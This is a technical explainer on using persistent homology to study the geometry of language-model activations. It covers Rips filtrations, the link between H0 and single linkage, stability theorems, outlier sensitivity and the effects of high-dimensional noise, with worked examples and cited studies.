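# Persistent homology as evidence about the geometry of learned representations

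## What persistent homology computes from a set of activations

Persistent homology, a method from topological data analysis, describes the shape of a finite set of points. It tracks the clusters, loops and enclosed voids that the points form as a distance scale grows, and it records the range of scales over which each one lasts. When researchers apply it to a neural network, each point is an activation, the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one input or token.

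Suppose a researcher gives a language model a few hundred sentences that mention a day of the week, and saves one activation per sentence. Each activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The points might form seven clusters, one per day, or a continuous ring that runs from Monday through Sunday and back to Monday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue in *Spokes, not a Ring* for seven discrete states where earlier work had fitted a continuous curve. Nobody can inspect such a space by eye, and a flat projection of it can create a pattern or hide one. Persistent homology avoids the projection because it needs only the distances between the points.

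### From inputs to a point cloud

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes one vector per token through a stack of layers. To collect activations, a researcher picks a layer, a token position and a set of prompts, runs the model on each prompt, and saves the vector at that layer and position, usually with a forward hook, a function that saves a layer's output while the model runs. *HOLE* (2025), a method for visualising how networks separate classes, collects its data this way. The saved vectors, treated as points in space, form a point cloud. Researchers call the arrangement of these points across many inputs the layer's representation.

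The choice of inputs, layer, token position and averaging changes the point cloud. Gupta and colleagues wrote 20 sentence templates, such as "On {day}, she missed her train", and filled each with all seven days. They compared layers 2 and 28 of the same model because they expected early and middle layers to represent the day and late layers to represent the model's predicted output. In a separate test, they took 49,678 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday, and read the activation at the weekday. They also averaged over the templates to get one point per day. A curve can be fitted through these seven averages, but they cannot show whether any input lands between two days, because averaging removes the spread.

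Other studies use the activation vector at the last token of the prompt, which can depend on all the tokens before it. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) does this with 250 prompts per condition at five evenly spaced layers, which gives a cloud of 250 points for each condition at each layer.

### Pieces, loops and voids

Homology assigns a shape a series of vector spaces, H0, H1, H2 and so on, one for each dimension. The dimensions of these spaces are called Betti numbers. β0 is the number of connected pieces, β1 the number of independent loops, and β2 the number of enclosed voids. A circle has Betti numbers 1, 1, 0. A torus, the surface of a doughnut, has 1, 2, 1 because it is one piece, has one loop around the hole and another around the tube, and encloses one void. Seven separate blobs have 7, 0, 0. So the two colleagues disagree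 about whether the Betti numbers are 7, 0, 0 or 1, 1, 0.

A finite set of points has no interesting topology of its own. A cloud of 250 activations has 250 pieces and no loops, whatever the network has learned. *A Roadmap for the Computation of Persistent Homology* (Otter, Porter and colleagues, 2015) describes how to get around this by thickening the cloud at many scales and tracking how the resulting shape changes.

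At scale ε, the thickening draws an edge between any two points whose distance is at most ε. It fills in a triangle when all three edges are present, a tetrahedron when all four faces are present, and so on, so a set of points is included when its largest pairwise distance is at most ε. The result is the Rips complex at scale ε. Raising ε adds edges and triangles and never removes any, so each complex contains those at smaller scales. This growing family is the Rips filtration. The complex changes only when ε reaches the distance between some pair of points, so a computer has only finitely many scales to check.

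### The unit square, worked through

If the points are the four corners of a square with sides of length 1, the sides enter at scale 1 and the diagonals at √2, about 1.41.

| Scale ε | Edges | Triangles | β0 | β1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from 0 up to 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| from 1 up to √2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| √2 and above | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The Betti numbers come from linear algebra. A cycle is a combination of edges with no loose ends, and a boundary is a cycle that filled triangles cover. β1 is the dimension of the space of cycles minus the dimension of the space of boundaries. Between 1 and √2 the only cycle is the circuit of four sides, and no triangles fill it, so β1 = 1 − 0 = 1. At √2 the diagonals raise the number of independent cycles to three and complete four triangles, whose outlines span all three dimensions, so β1 = 3 − 3 = 0.

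In persistent homology, the loop is born at scale 1 and dies at scale √2. The range of scales from birth to death is called a bar, and its length, here about 0.41, is the feature's persistence. (Some authors use the ratio of death to birth instead, which here is about 1.41.) The square also has four H0 bars, all born at 0. Three die at 1, when the sides join the corners, and one never dies, because a single piece always remains.

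Mémoli and Singhal (2019), in *A Primer on Persistent Homology of Finite Metric Spaces*, compute the persistent homology of the same square with a different distance, the sum of the coordinate differences. Opposite corners are then 2 apart, so the loop lasts from 1 to 2. Its persistence is 1, more than twice its value under the previous distance.

Voids behave the same way one dimension up. For example, suppose six points lie at distance 1 from the origin, one in each direction along three perpendicular axes. At scale √2, every pair is joined except the three opposite pairs, and the triangles form a hollow octahedron. The void is born at this scale and dies at 2, when opposite points connect and the inside fills.

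Mémoli and Singhal show why computing only the Betti numbers at each scale loses information. Suppose a Betti number is 1, 2 and 1 at three successive scales. One feature could have lasted throughout while another appeared only at the second scale, or the original feature could have disappeared after the second scale while the new one survived. Persistent homology distinguishes these cases because it follows each feature from one complex into the next, and a theorem guarantees that the resulting set of bars is unique.

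A barcode shows each bar as a horizontal interval, and a persistence diagram plots it as a point, with birth on the horizontal axis and death on the vertical axis. Every point lies above the diagonal, and the points for short bars lie close to it.

The number of simplices to track grows quickly with the number of points. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* uses overlapping subsamples of 160 points and computes homology only up to H1. A set of 160 points has 12,720 possible edges and 669,920 possible triangles, and computing H2 would also require about 26 million possible tetrahedra.

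### H0 is single linkage under another name

Every H0 bar in a Rips filtration starts at 0, since each point begins as its own piece, and a bar ends when an edge joins two separate pieces. Kruskal's 1956 algorithm goes through all pairs of points from the closest to the furthest and keeps a pair only if it connects two pieces that are still separate. The edges it keeps form the minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that links all the points with the smallest total length. Each of these edges ends exactly one H0 bar, and no other edge ends one. A cloud of n points therefore has n − 1 finite H0 bars, and their lengths are the lengths of the tree's edges.

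*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to compare neural networks. *Topological Residual Asymmetry for Bivariate Causal Direction* (2026) proves it and notes that death values depend on the convention used. If a ball of radius r grows around each point, two points connect when r reaches half the distance between them, so every death is half the edge length. Two studies can report values that differ by a factor of two for this reason alone.

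The same procedure is known in clustering as single linkage, which starts with every point alone and repeatedly merges the two groups whose closest members are nearest to each other. It produces a dendrogram, a tree diagram in which the height of each join is the distance at which the merge happened. Mémoli and Singhal give an example with three points a, b and c, where a and b are 0.4 apart, b and c are 0.6 apart, and a and c are 0.7 apart. The merges happen at 0.4 and 0.6, and the two finite H0 bars end at the same distances. The edge of length 0.7 merges nothing. *Group Invariance and Computational Sufficiency* (2018) credits Gower and Ross with showing in 1969 that the spanning tree is enough to rebuild the dendrogram.

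So H0 contains nothing about clusters that single linkage did not already provide, and the bars alone contain slightly less. Four points on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 6 have gaps of 1, 2 and 3, which are also the lengths of the finite H0 bars. Points at 0, 1, 4 and 6 have gaps of 1, 3 and 2, which give the same bars. But at a scale of 2.5 the first set splits into a group of three and a single point, while the second splits into two pairs. *The Fiber of the Persistence Map for Functions on the Interval* (2017) and *From Trees to Barcodes and Back Again II* (2021) treat this problem in general and count the trees that share a barcode. To recover the dendrogram, a researcher has to keep the endpoints of each spanning-tree edge as well as its length. In the weekday example, six long H0 bars are evidence of seven groups at some scale, but they don't show whether the groups are the seven days or six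 stray points and everything else.

### Why long bars count as structure

When points are scattered over a thin band around a circle, they leave small accidental holes between them. Each hole produces an H1 bar that is born at roughly the typical spacing of the points and dies soon after. The bar for the loop around the band is born once the scale bridges the widest gap along the band, and it survives until the scale is comparable to the size of the circle. With a dense sample, the barcode therefore has one long bar and many short ones, and it is natural to treat the long bar as the circle and the short ones as accidents of sampling.

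Practitioners typically interpret the long bars in a barcode as recovering the homology of the "true" space from which the points came, as Adams and Moy note in *Topology Applied to Machine Learning* (2021). Theorems support this when the sample is dense enough and lies close enough to that space, and a stability theorem limits how far the bars can move when the points move a little. In *On the Effectiveness of Persistent Homology* (2022), Turkeš, Montúfar and Otter tested this interpretation on 1,000 clouds of 1,000 points each, drawn from 20 shapes with 0, 1, 2, 4 or 9 holes. A standard classifier given only the lengths of the ten longest H1 bars predicted the number of holes well, even after the researchers added noise. However, they used a filtration built to resist outliers rather than the plain Rips filtration.

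The other half of the reading, that short bars are noise, has less support. In *Persistent Homology Detects Curvature*, Bubenik, Hull and colleagues (2019) sampled points from disks cut out of surfaces with different curvature. Every disk is one piece with no holes, so they all have the same homology, but the researchers could still estimate curvature from the barcodes of 1,000-point samples, with a typical error of 0.017 over a range from −2 to 2. Turkeš and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 500 points and found that predictions got worse when they kept only the ten longest bars, because the information was spread over many short ones.

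They also found an exception to the rule in the opposite direction. Using a filtration that measures distance from a line, they could separate convex shapes from concave ones by the second-longest H0 bar alone. Every shape in that dataset was a single piece, so the usual reading would treat a second long H0 bar as topological noise. Otter and colleagues had already warned in 2015 that dismissing short bars as noise is widespread but "not correct in general".

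All of these tests used synthetic shapes in two or three dimensions, and the researchers knew the right answer beforehand. Activations have thousands of coordinates, samples are often a few hundred points, and nobody knows the true shape. The sections that follow are all about whether a long bar is still good evidence of structure under those conditions.

### Topology, geometry, and which one a diagram contains

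Topology describes how a shape is connected, regardless of bending or stretching, so a circle, a square outline and a crumpled rubber band all count as one loop. Geometry describes distances, angles and curvature.

A persistence diagram contains both topological and geometric information. Every bar represents a topological feature of the Rips complex, but both ends of a finite bar are distances, so its length is a geometric quantity. If the unit square is stretched into a rectangle with sides 1 and 10, the outline is still one loop, but the loop among the four corners is now born at 10 and dies at √101, about 10.05, so its persistence drops from 0.41 to 0.05. Doubling every activation doubles the length of every finite bar. Rotating the whole cloud leaves the diagram unchanged because it preserves all distances. Since the diagram depends only on distances, it does not show which direction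 in activation space a loop occupies or which concept the loop might correspond to.

This affects the argument about seven clusters and a ring. If seven tight clumps sit at equal steps around a circle of radius 1, neighbouring clumps are about 0.87 apart. The cloud therefore has seven pieces until the scale reaches 0.87, when the clumps link into a loop that lasts until about 1.95. If points are instead spread densely and evenly around the same circle, all the finite H0 bars end almost immediately, and the loop is born near 0 and dies at about 1.73. Both clouds have a prominent H1 bar, so reporting "one persistent loop" does not settle the disagreement between the two colleagues. Their claims differ in the distance scale at which the H0 bars end and the H1 bar begins.

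In the example of the seven clumps, the loop runs through all the classes and describes how they are arranged relative to one another. This counts against the common view that separation between classes is a matter of clusters and that a loop describes the shape of a single class. *HOLE* relies on H0 because it takes this view.

You et al. tried to separate the two ingredients in real networks while testing the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation. They took the same n samples in two models, computed a minimum spanning tree in each, and divided the number of shared edges by n − 1. Then they put the edge lengths on a common scale and added a penalty for each shared edge whose length differed between the models. Across vision and language models, agreement on the edges held up after a correction for chance and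 generally rose with model capacity. As the penalty became stricter, the agreement weakened and the rise with capacity flattened out. So these models agree on which samples are linked much more than on how far apart the linked samples are. Even the edges are not purely topological, though, because Kruskal's algorithm selects them by the ranking of the distances, ignoring only their sizes.

### How widely researchers use it

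Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023) surveyed the field in *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* and found that work on internal representations and activations was its largest branch. Sekuloski, Kitanovski and colleagues (2026) give the best count for transformers in *Exploring the Potential of Topological Data Analysis for Explainable Large Language Models*. They searched six databases for work published up to August 2025, found 451 records, and kept 26 studies after removing duplicates and irrelevant papers. Of these, 11 compute full persistent homology, and nearly two thirds use some persistence-based method. Almost all of them stop at H0 and H1. Most compress the bars into a summary statistic, and only a few explicitly distinguish long-lived from short-lived features. Formal significance tests are rare, so in most of this literature the analyst judges whether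 a bar is long enough to matter.

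## What the stability theorem guarantees, and what it does not

Researchers who interpret a long bar as evidence of structure usually appeal to the stability theorem, which limits how far the bars can move when the data change slightly. Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer (2005) proved the original version in *Stability of Persistence Diagrams*. They argued that a feature's importance and its stability are nearly the same, since one can measure importance by how much the data would have to change before the feature disappeared. Making this precise requires one measure of change for diagrams and another for data.

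### Measuring change in diagrams and in point clouds

The bottleneck distance compares two persistence diagrams by matching each point in either diagram with a point in the other or a point on the diagonal. The distance between two matched points is the difference in their births or the difference in their deaths, whichever is larger. The bottleneck distance is the largest such distance in a matching, minimized over all matchings. A point's distance to the diagonal is half its persistence, because the nearest diagonal point has both coordinates midway between the original point's birth and death.

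The loop formed by the corners of the unit square persists from 1 to 1.41, and the loop formed by the corners of the 1-by-10 rectangle persists from 10 to 10.05. The two loops are a distance of 9 from each other, but only 0.21 and 0.02 from the diagonal, so the bottleneck distance between the two H1 diagrams is 0.21. A small bottleneck distance guarantees that every bar longer than twice that distance has a partner in the other diagram, with both endpoints within that distance of its own, but the two diagrams need not contain the same loops.

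For two point clouds in the same space, the Hausdorff distance is the smallest r such that every point of each cloud lies within r of some point of the other. The Gromov-Hausdorff distance also works for clouds in different spaces, such as activations from two models of different width, because it uses only the distances inside each cloud. A pairing matches points of one cloud with points of the other so that every point appears in at least one pair. Its distortion is the largest amount by which the distance between two points in one cloud differs from the distance between their partners in the other. The Gromov-Hausdorff distance is half the smallest distortion of any pairing, and for clouds in the same space it never exceeds the Hausdorff distance.

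### The theorem and why it holds

The 2005 version concerns two functions on the same space, such as the distance from each location to the nearest point in each of two data sets. If the functions differ by at most ε everywhere, the bottleneck distance between their diagrams is at most ε. The theorem has mild conditions, requiring that the functions are continuous, the space can be triangulated, and the homology is finite-dimensional and changes at only finitely many levels.

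For Rips filtrations, Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012) proved the corresponding result in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes*:

bottleneck distance between the diagrams of X and Y ≤ 2 × Gromov-Hausdorff distance between X and Y

An earlier proof covered only finite clouds. The 2012 version also covers bounded continuous shapes, so it applies when comparing a sample with the shape it came from. No constant smaller than 2 would work for all clouds. *An Introduction to Multiparameter Persistence* (2022) omits the 2, which fits a convention that measures scale as half the distance between points.

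The proof starts from a pairing of X with Y that has distortion ε. Two points of X within distance a of each other have partners in Y within a + ε. So every edge and triangle in the Rips complex of X at scale a has a counterpart in the complex of Y at scale a + ε, and the same holds in the other direction. A loop in X at scale a can therefore be carried into Y at scale a + ε and back into X at scale a + 2ε. Up to filled triangles, this gives the same loop as raising the scale in X from a to a + 2ε. If the loop were filled in Y at scale a + ε, it would also be filled in X at scale a + 2ε. So any loop in X that lasts longer than 2ε must also exist in Y. A general algebraic theorem turns this two-way relation, called an interleaving, into a matching of bars in which no endpoint moves by more than ε.

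Chazal and colleagues point out that the proof of the stability theorem does not use the triangle inequality. The theorem therefore also covers dissimilarities that are not true distances, such as one minus the cosine of the angle between two activations.

For a researcher with a cloud of activations, the theorem gives a simple rule. If no activation moves by more than δ, no pairwise distance changes by more than 2δ, so a bar's birth can rise by at most 2δ and its death can fall by at most 2δ. A loop with persistence p survives as long as δ is below p/4. The loop in a densely sampled unit circle has persistence of about 1.73, so every point could move by up to 0.43, in any direction, without destroying it. (In a space with thousands of dimensions, small noise on each coordinate can add up to a large movement, which is the subject of the next section.)

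The theorem also applies when comparing two layers on the same inputs. With 250 prompts, each prompt has one activation in each layer, and each layer has 31,125 pairwise distances between activations. The bottleneck distance between the two layers' diagrams is at most the largest change in any of these distances from one layer to the other.

### One point at the centre of a circle

Suppose points are spread densely around a circle of radius 1. The loop is born at a scale near 0 and dies at √3, about 1.73, when edges become long enough to form a triangle around the centre. If we add a single point at the centre, it lies at distance 1 from every other point, so it connects to all of them at scale 1. Each short edge along the circle then forms a filled triangle with the centre, and together these triangles cover the disk. The loop now dies at 1 instead of 1.73, even if the circle has a million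 points.

This is consistent with the theorem. The new point, at the centre, is 1 away from the nearest point on the circle, so the Hausdorff distance between the clouds is 1 and the theorem allows births and deaths to move by up to 2. The Gromov-Hausdorff distance gives a tighter limit. If we pair the centre with one point on the circle and every other point with itself, no distance changes by more than 1, so the Gromov-Hausdorff distance is at most 1/2 and births and deaths can move by at most 1. The death moved by 0.73, which is within both limits.

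The theorem helps little here because both distances depend on the worst point in the cloud, and one point in a million can be arbitrarily far off. Bendich, Bubenik and Wagner (2015) show this on a noisy sample in *Stabilizing the unstable output of persistent homology computations*. Scattering three points inside a ring of 150 moved the ring's point in the H1 diagram much closer to the diagonal. In *Robust Persistence Diagrams using Reproducing Kernels*, Vishwanath, Kuriki and colleagues (2020) give a similar example, where a few outliers also created spurious loops.

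Clusters are just as sensitive to single points. Suppose activations for the seven days of the week form tight clumps evenly spaced around a unit circle. Neighbouring clumps are 0.87 apart, so the diagram has six finite H0 bars of that length. One activation halfway between Monday and Tuesday replaces one of these bars with two bars of length 0.43. An outlier outside the ring, 4 away from the nearest clump, does not change the loop but adds an H0 bar of length 4, which is longer than any bar the days produce.

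### Outputs that the theorem does not cover

A researcher who finds a persistent loop usually wants to know which inputs it passes through. Software can report the edge that created the loop and a representative cycle, which is a particular chain of edges that goes around it. Users most want to interpret these outputs, but the outputs are unstable, a problem Bendich and colleagues call the "Fundamental Conundrum of Topological Data Analysis".

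One of their examples is a curve with nine corners, shaped like a large lobe joined to a small one. It has a gap of 0.2 at the far end of the small lobe and a slightly wider gap at the neck between the lobes. The far-end gap closes first, so the algorithm attributes the large loop, whose persistence is 9.8, to the edge across that gap. If the corners shift by a few hundredths, the neck closes first, and the algorithm attributes the loop to the edge there instead. The length of the large bar barely changes, but the edge that supposedly explains it is in a different place. In a language model, a similarly small shift could change which two prompts appear to close a ring.

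The problem also occurs in real data. In a study of brain arteries, the length of the 28th-longest H0 bar correlated with the subject's age. To see whether that bar could be traced to a place in the brain, Bendich and colleagues found its starting point in one subject, drew a ball around it, and repeated the computation 1,000 times, adding slight random noise to the coordinates each time. The starting point stayed inside the ball in only 47% of the runs, and in much of the rest it moved to one other location.

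Their remedy is to report this kind of average rather than a single location. They prove that the average changes smoothly with the data, but it depends on how much noise the analyst adds. They suggest adding at least as much noise as the estimated measurement noise.

Thresholds can also turn a small change in the data into a different result. Suppose an analyst counts every bar longer than 0.50 as a real feature, and one bar has length 0.51. The theorem allows tiny movements of the points to lower that bar's death by 0.02, which removes it from the count. Thresholds applied before the computation can matter even more. Analysts often clean a cloud by discarding points in sparse regions, as Carlsson and colleagues did before they found a Klein bottle (a closed surface with no inside or outside) in patches of natural images. Bendich and colleagues note that a slightly different density threshold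 is not guaranteed to give a similar diagram, because a small change may let several outliers back in.

The theorem applies to a change of distance function, but the limit it gives is then usually too large to be useful. For the unit square, replacing the straight-line distance with the sum of coordinate differences lengthens the diagonals by 0.59 and moves the death of the loop by the same amount. Some other filtrations have only a partial guarantee. The witness complex, for example, saves computation by using only a few landmark points as corners and the rest of the data to determine which landmarks to join. Chazal and colleagues prove that its diagrams are stable if the landmarks stay fixed, but show that stability can fail when the landmarks change. In their example, landmarks at 0 and 1 on a line form a single piece from scale 0 on. Adding landmarks at −0.01 and 1.01, without more data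 to connect them, splits the complex into two pieces that stay apart until scale 0.99.

Even when all its conditions hold, the stability theorem only compares one point cloud with another. Suppose the average activations for the seven weekdays lie evenly around a unit circle. Their loop appears at scale 0.87 and disappears at 1.95, so it survives if each average moves by less than 0.27. This guarantee covers the seven averages but not the individual inputs behind them, and it doesn't establish whether the model uses the ring for anything.

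### Noise on images of handwritten digits

Turkeš, Nys and colleagues (2021) tested how useful the guarantee is in practice in *Noise robustness of persistent homology on greyscale images, across filtrations and signatures*. They altered the first 1,000 images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by rotating, translating or stretching the digit, adjusting brightness or contrast, or adding noise. They used Gaussian noise, which changes grey values slightly, salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and shot noise, which makes the dark pixels randomly lighter or darker.

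They computed H0 and H1 with six filtrations. Four used the pixel grid, and two, Rips and an outlier-resistant alternative, treated the dark pixels as a point cloud. They then encoded the bars as a persistence diagram, as a persistence landscape (a stack of tent-shaped functions, built from one tent per bar) or as a persistence image (a blurred version of the diagram on a grid). For each combination, they trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to recognise the digits using 70% of the clean images, then tested it on the remaining 30%, both clean and altered.

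Under salt-and-pepper and shot noise, accuracy fell by at least 35% relative to clean images for every filtration, for at least one combination of homology group and encoding. Gaussian noise did little damage except with the filtration that used grey values directly. A classifier using the raw pixels lost no accuracy under any of the three kinds of noise, but did much worse when the digits changed position or shape. Some topological features seemed robust only because they were useless even on clean images. H0 on black-and-white versions of the images scored 10%, chance level for ten digits, so noise could hardly make it worse.

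The experiment also shows that the theoretical limit can be loose. Rotation changed the grey values by 2,708 on average, measured across the whole image, and Gaussian noise changed them by 413. Yet the diagrams hardly changed under rotation and changed much more under Gaussian noise. The size of a change in the input limits how much the diagram can change, but it is a poor predictor of how much the diagram does change.

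Most studies of transformers use summaries, such as landscapes and persistence images, in place of full diagrams. Turkeš and colleagues point out that these summaries lose the stability guarantee when researchers compare them by Euclidean distance, as they usually do. A paper that cites the stability theorem and then feeds such vectors to a classifier is relying on a result that doesn't apply.

Handwritten digits are hard for topological methods because they have at most two holes, and one bad pixel can create or break a hole. The researchers expected better results on data where the number of holes varies widely between classes. But a claim that activations form a ring resembles the digit case, because it depends on a single loop.

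### Repairs, and the setting that each one adds

The Rips filtration is sensitive to outliers because it behaves much like the distance from each location to the nearest data point, which a single stray point can change. The distance-to-measure instead takes the root-mean-square distance from each location to the nearest fraction m of the data. A common default is m = 0.1, which uses the nearest 10% of the points.

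Suppose the earlier circle is sampled at 1,000 evenly spaced points, with a ball of radius r growing around each one. The loop dies at r = 1, and adding a point at the centre lowers the death to 0.5. (These values are radii, so they differ from the Rips values.) With the distance-to-measure at m = 0.1, the value at the centre is 1 without the outlier. With the outlier, the nearest 100 points are the outlier itself and 99 points at distance 1, which gives 0.995, so the outlier has almost no effect. The drawback is that the loop now appears at about 0.18 instead of 0, because even at a location on the circle the distance-to-measure averages over a tenth of the points.

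The choice of m can also erase real structure. Suppose a model places the twelve months in tight, equally large clumps around a unit circle. With the ordinary distance, each clump's H0 bar runs from 0 to 0.26. With m = 0.1, it runs from about 0.19 to 0.26, because each month holds only 8.3% of the points and the average has to include points from the next month. The seven weekdays would avoid this problem, since each holds 14%. On the MNIST images, diagrams from this filtration were much less sensitive to salt-and-pepper noise than Rips diagrams, but the classifier's accuracy still fell.

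Another approach estimates how densely the points lie and tracks the regions above a falling density level. Vishwanath and colleagues use a robust estimate that iteratively gives less weight to points far from the rest of the data. To measure the effect of one outlier, they add a tiny amount of probability at a chosen location and calculate how fast the diagram moves in bottleneck distance. They prove an upper limit on this speed for their method and find the method less sensitive than the ordinary density estimate and the distance-to-measure. The analyst has to choose a kernel bandwidth, which sets how far each point's influence spreads, and a loss function, which sets how strongly to discount outliers.

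Such filtrations are also hard to apply to neural networks, because they normally require a density value at every cell of a grid. With ten steps per axis, a grid has a thousand cells in three dimensions and 10²⁰ in twenty. Activations have thousands of coordinates, so a researcher would first have to project them into a few dimensions, a step persistent homology was meant to avoid.

In *Intrinsic Persistent Homology via Density-Based Metric Learning*, Borghini, Fernández and colleagues (2020) avoid the grid by changing the distance. Their sample Fermat distance between two points is the smallest total along any path that hops between data points, where each hop adds its length raised to a power p greater than 1. Many short hops add up to less than one long hop covering the same distance, so the minimizing paths stay in dense regions.

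With 100 evenly spaced points on the unit circle and p = 3, the distance between neighbours is about 0.00025 and the distance halfway around is about 0.012. An outlier at the centre is at distance 1 from the circle. The loop is born and dies before scale 0.01, well before the outlier connects to anything, so the loop's bar is the same with and without the outlier. Borghini and colleagues prove this in general for loops and higher-dimensional features, provided that the outliers are isolated enough and p is large enough. The result does not hold for H0, where the outlier in this example adds a bar of length 1, thousands of times longer than the others.

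They tested the method on a trefoil knot, a closed curve in three dimensions that winds around itself. The knot is a single loop, so it should have one long H1 bar. They drew a noisy sample of 1,500 points, added 10 outliers, and compared three distances.

| Distance | Long H1 bars without outliers | Long H1 bars with outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 4 | 4 |
| Path length through each point's 10 nearest neighbours | 1 | 4 |
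| Fermat, p = 3 | 1 | 1 |

The outliers did not change the Euclidean result, which was wrong with and without them. Strands of the knot pass close to each other, so the Rips complex joins them at a small scale and forms extra loops. These loops produce long bars, and the stability theorem limits how much small changes in the data can alter them, just as it does for the correct bar.

Borghini and colleagues also found, on another curve, that the number of apparent clusters grew with the power p, because points in sparse regions moved farther from the rest. This matters for disputes about whether a representation is continuous. If activations within a weekday are 0.1 apart and the gap to the next weekday is 0.87, the gap is about 9 times the spacing under the Euclidean distance and about 660 times under the Fermat distance with p = 3. A continuous ring with a few thinly sampled stretches could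 therefore look like a set of separate clusters.

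## Noise in high-dimensional activation spaces

The stability theorem guarantees that the loop in a densely sampled unit circle survives if no point moves by more than about 0.43. Noise that looks negligible in any one coordinate can exceed this limit when there are many coordinates, because noise with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates typically moves a point by σ√d. In 50 dimensions, the guarantee no longer holds once σ exceeds about 0.06. In 4,096 dimensions, a common width for language model activations, the threshold is about 0.007.

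The loop may still survive beyond that point, because the theorem allows for the worst possible arrangement of movements, while noise is random. The effect of random noise on a barcode depends on the number of dimensions and the strength of the structure relative to the noise.

### How noise makes all distances alike

If independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ shifts every coordinate of two points at distance δ, their expected squared distance rises from δ² to δ² + 2σ²d, where d is the number of coordinates. The difference between the noise values has variance 2σ² in each coordinate, and these variances add up. Almost all of the noise is perpendicular to the line between the points, so the true distance and the noise combine as in Pythagoras' theorem.

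*Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* (Damrich, Berens and Kobak, 2023) illustrates the problem with a circle of radius 1 in d = 50 dimensions and noise of standard deviation σ = 0.25 per coordinate. The noise adds about 2σ²d = 6.25 to each squared distance, so neighbouring points on a densely sampled circle go from almost 0 apart to about √6.25 = 2.5 apart. The loop now appears at about 2.5 and dies at about √(3 + 6.25) ≈ 3.04, whereas without noise it appears near 0 and dies at √3 ≈ 1.73. Its persistence drops from about 1.73 to roughly 0.54.

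The noise adds a different amount to each squared distance, so it can change the order in which edges enter the Rips filtration. If it added exactly 6.25 to every squared distance, the order would stay the same, and an analyst could recover the original barcode by subtracting 6.25 from each squared distance. As the number of dimensions grows, the gap between birth and death keeps shrinking, but the standard deviation of the distance between two neighbours stays at about σ.

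| Dimensions | Typical distance between neighbours | Scale at which the loop dies | Gap | Scatter of a neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.50 | 3.04 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 500 | 7.91 | 8.09 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 5,000 | 25.00 | 25.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

These are typical values. In a finite sample, some edges are shorter by chance, which shifts both birth and death. The gap between them still narrows as the dimension grows. By 500 dimensions it is smaller than the random scatter, and the true loop is hard to tell from accidental ones.

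The barcodes that Damrich and colleagues computed follow this pattern. In two dimensions, noise made the loop die earlier but did not change when it was born, because some points landed inside the ring and acted like the outliers of the previous section. In 20 dimensions, the loop was born later. In 50 dimensions, it was born and died later and could not be distinguished from the spurious loops, although no points lay in the middle of the ring.

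They also proved that if two point clouds differ in noise level, then in a high enough dimension every loop in the noisier cloud is born after every loop in the other has died. For example, in 5,000 dimensions, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.30 moves the typical distance between points from 25 to 30. The barcodes of two sets of activations would then look completely different even if both sets came from the same circle.

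### The limit theorems for Rips and Čech filtrations

Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues (2024) proved how the whole persistence diagram behaves as the dimension d goes to infinity while the number of points n stays fixed. They assume that the true structure occupies only s coordinates, where s is smaller than n and does not grow with d. All d coordinates receive independent noise with mean zero and the same variance ν.

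Under these assumptions, every pairwise distance is √(2νd) plus a random term that stays bounded as d grows. The points therefore approach the corners of a regular simplex, which, like an equilateral triangle, has all its corners equally far apart. In the Rips filtration of a regular simplex, all edges and triangles enter at the same scale, so n − 1 H0 bars end there and no loop appears.

For H0, the bottleneck distance between the true diagram and the observed one grows like half the typical distance between points. For loops and voids, it stays bounded but does not shrink to zero, which only means that all the observed bars stay short. As the dimension grows, the observed bars move to ever larger scales, and each true bar ends up matched to the diagonal instead of to an observed bar.

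The Čech filtration, which fills a triangle only when balls around its three corners share a point, does worse. Among equally distant points, the edges appear when the balls have radius 0.71√(νd), and the triangles fill in only at 0.82√(νd). In between, there is a loop for every independent cycle in the complete graph, so 250 points produce 30,876 loops. With σ = 0.25 and 5,000 dimensions, each of these noise loops has a persistence of about 1.9, while the true loop of a noise-free unit circle has a persistence of 1.

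Even very small noise can distort distances in high dimensions. In a numerical check, Hiraoka and colleagues drew 500 points from a square with sides of length 2 and added noise with a variance of 0.00001 (a standard deviation of about 0.003) to each coordinate. In 10,000 dimensions, this noise alone puts any two points about 0.45 apart, ten times the average distance between nearest neighbours in the square.

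### Reducing the dimension first

One remedy is to discard the coordinates that contain only noise. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the points vary most. Hiraoka and colleagues analysed a normalised version that keeps the first s of these directions and rescales them to equal variance. They proved that the Rips diagram then stays within a bounded distance of the true one, however large d becomes.

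The proof also shows that when the number of points is fixed and the number of noisy coordinates grows, the directions of greatest variance come from the noise. The persistence diagram after PCA converges to the one PCA would produce from the noise alone, and the expected squared distance between two points is 2s whatever their true distance was. The bars stop drifting away, but they contain no information about the original shape, as Hiraoka and colleagues acknowledge.

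PCA did better when Damrich and colleagues tried it on 1,000 points in 50 dimensions, where there are enough points to find the plane of a circle. It performed about as well as their preferred method on the circle, and worse on two linked circles and on a circle pinched almost into a figure eight. Normalising gave no consistent benefit. Keeping too many directions left noise in, and keeping too few removed part of the shape, so the analyst has to know the true dimension in advance, and in most studies of activations it is unknown.

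### Distances that follow the neighbour graph

Even when all distances are similar, a point's nearest neighbours are more likely than other points to be its neighbours in the noise-free data. Damrich and colleagues therefore link each point to its k nearest neighbours, compute a new distance from this graph, and use that distance to build the Rips filtration.

The simplest choice is the length of the shortest path through the graph, but a single wrong edge across the ring creates a shortcut. Effective resistance avoids this by taking all paths into account. It is the electrical resistance between two points when every edge is treated as a one-ohm resistor. It also equals the average number of steps a random walk takes to get from one point to the other and back, divided by the sum of all the points' neighbour counts. In large graphs this value depends almost entirely on how many neighbours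 the two points have, so Damrich and colleagues use a corrected version that subtracts the part due to those neighbour counts.

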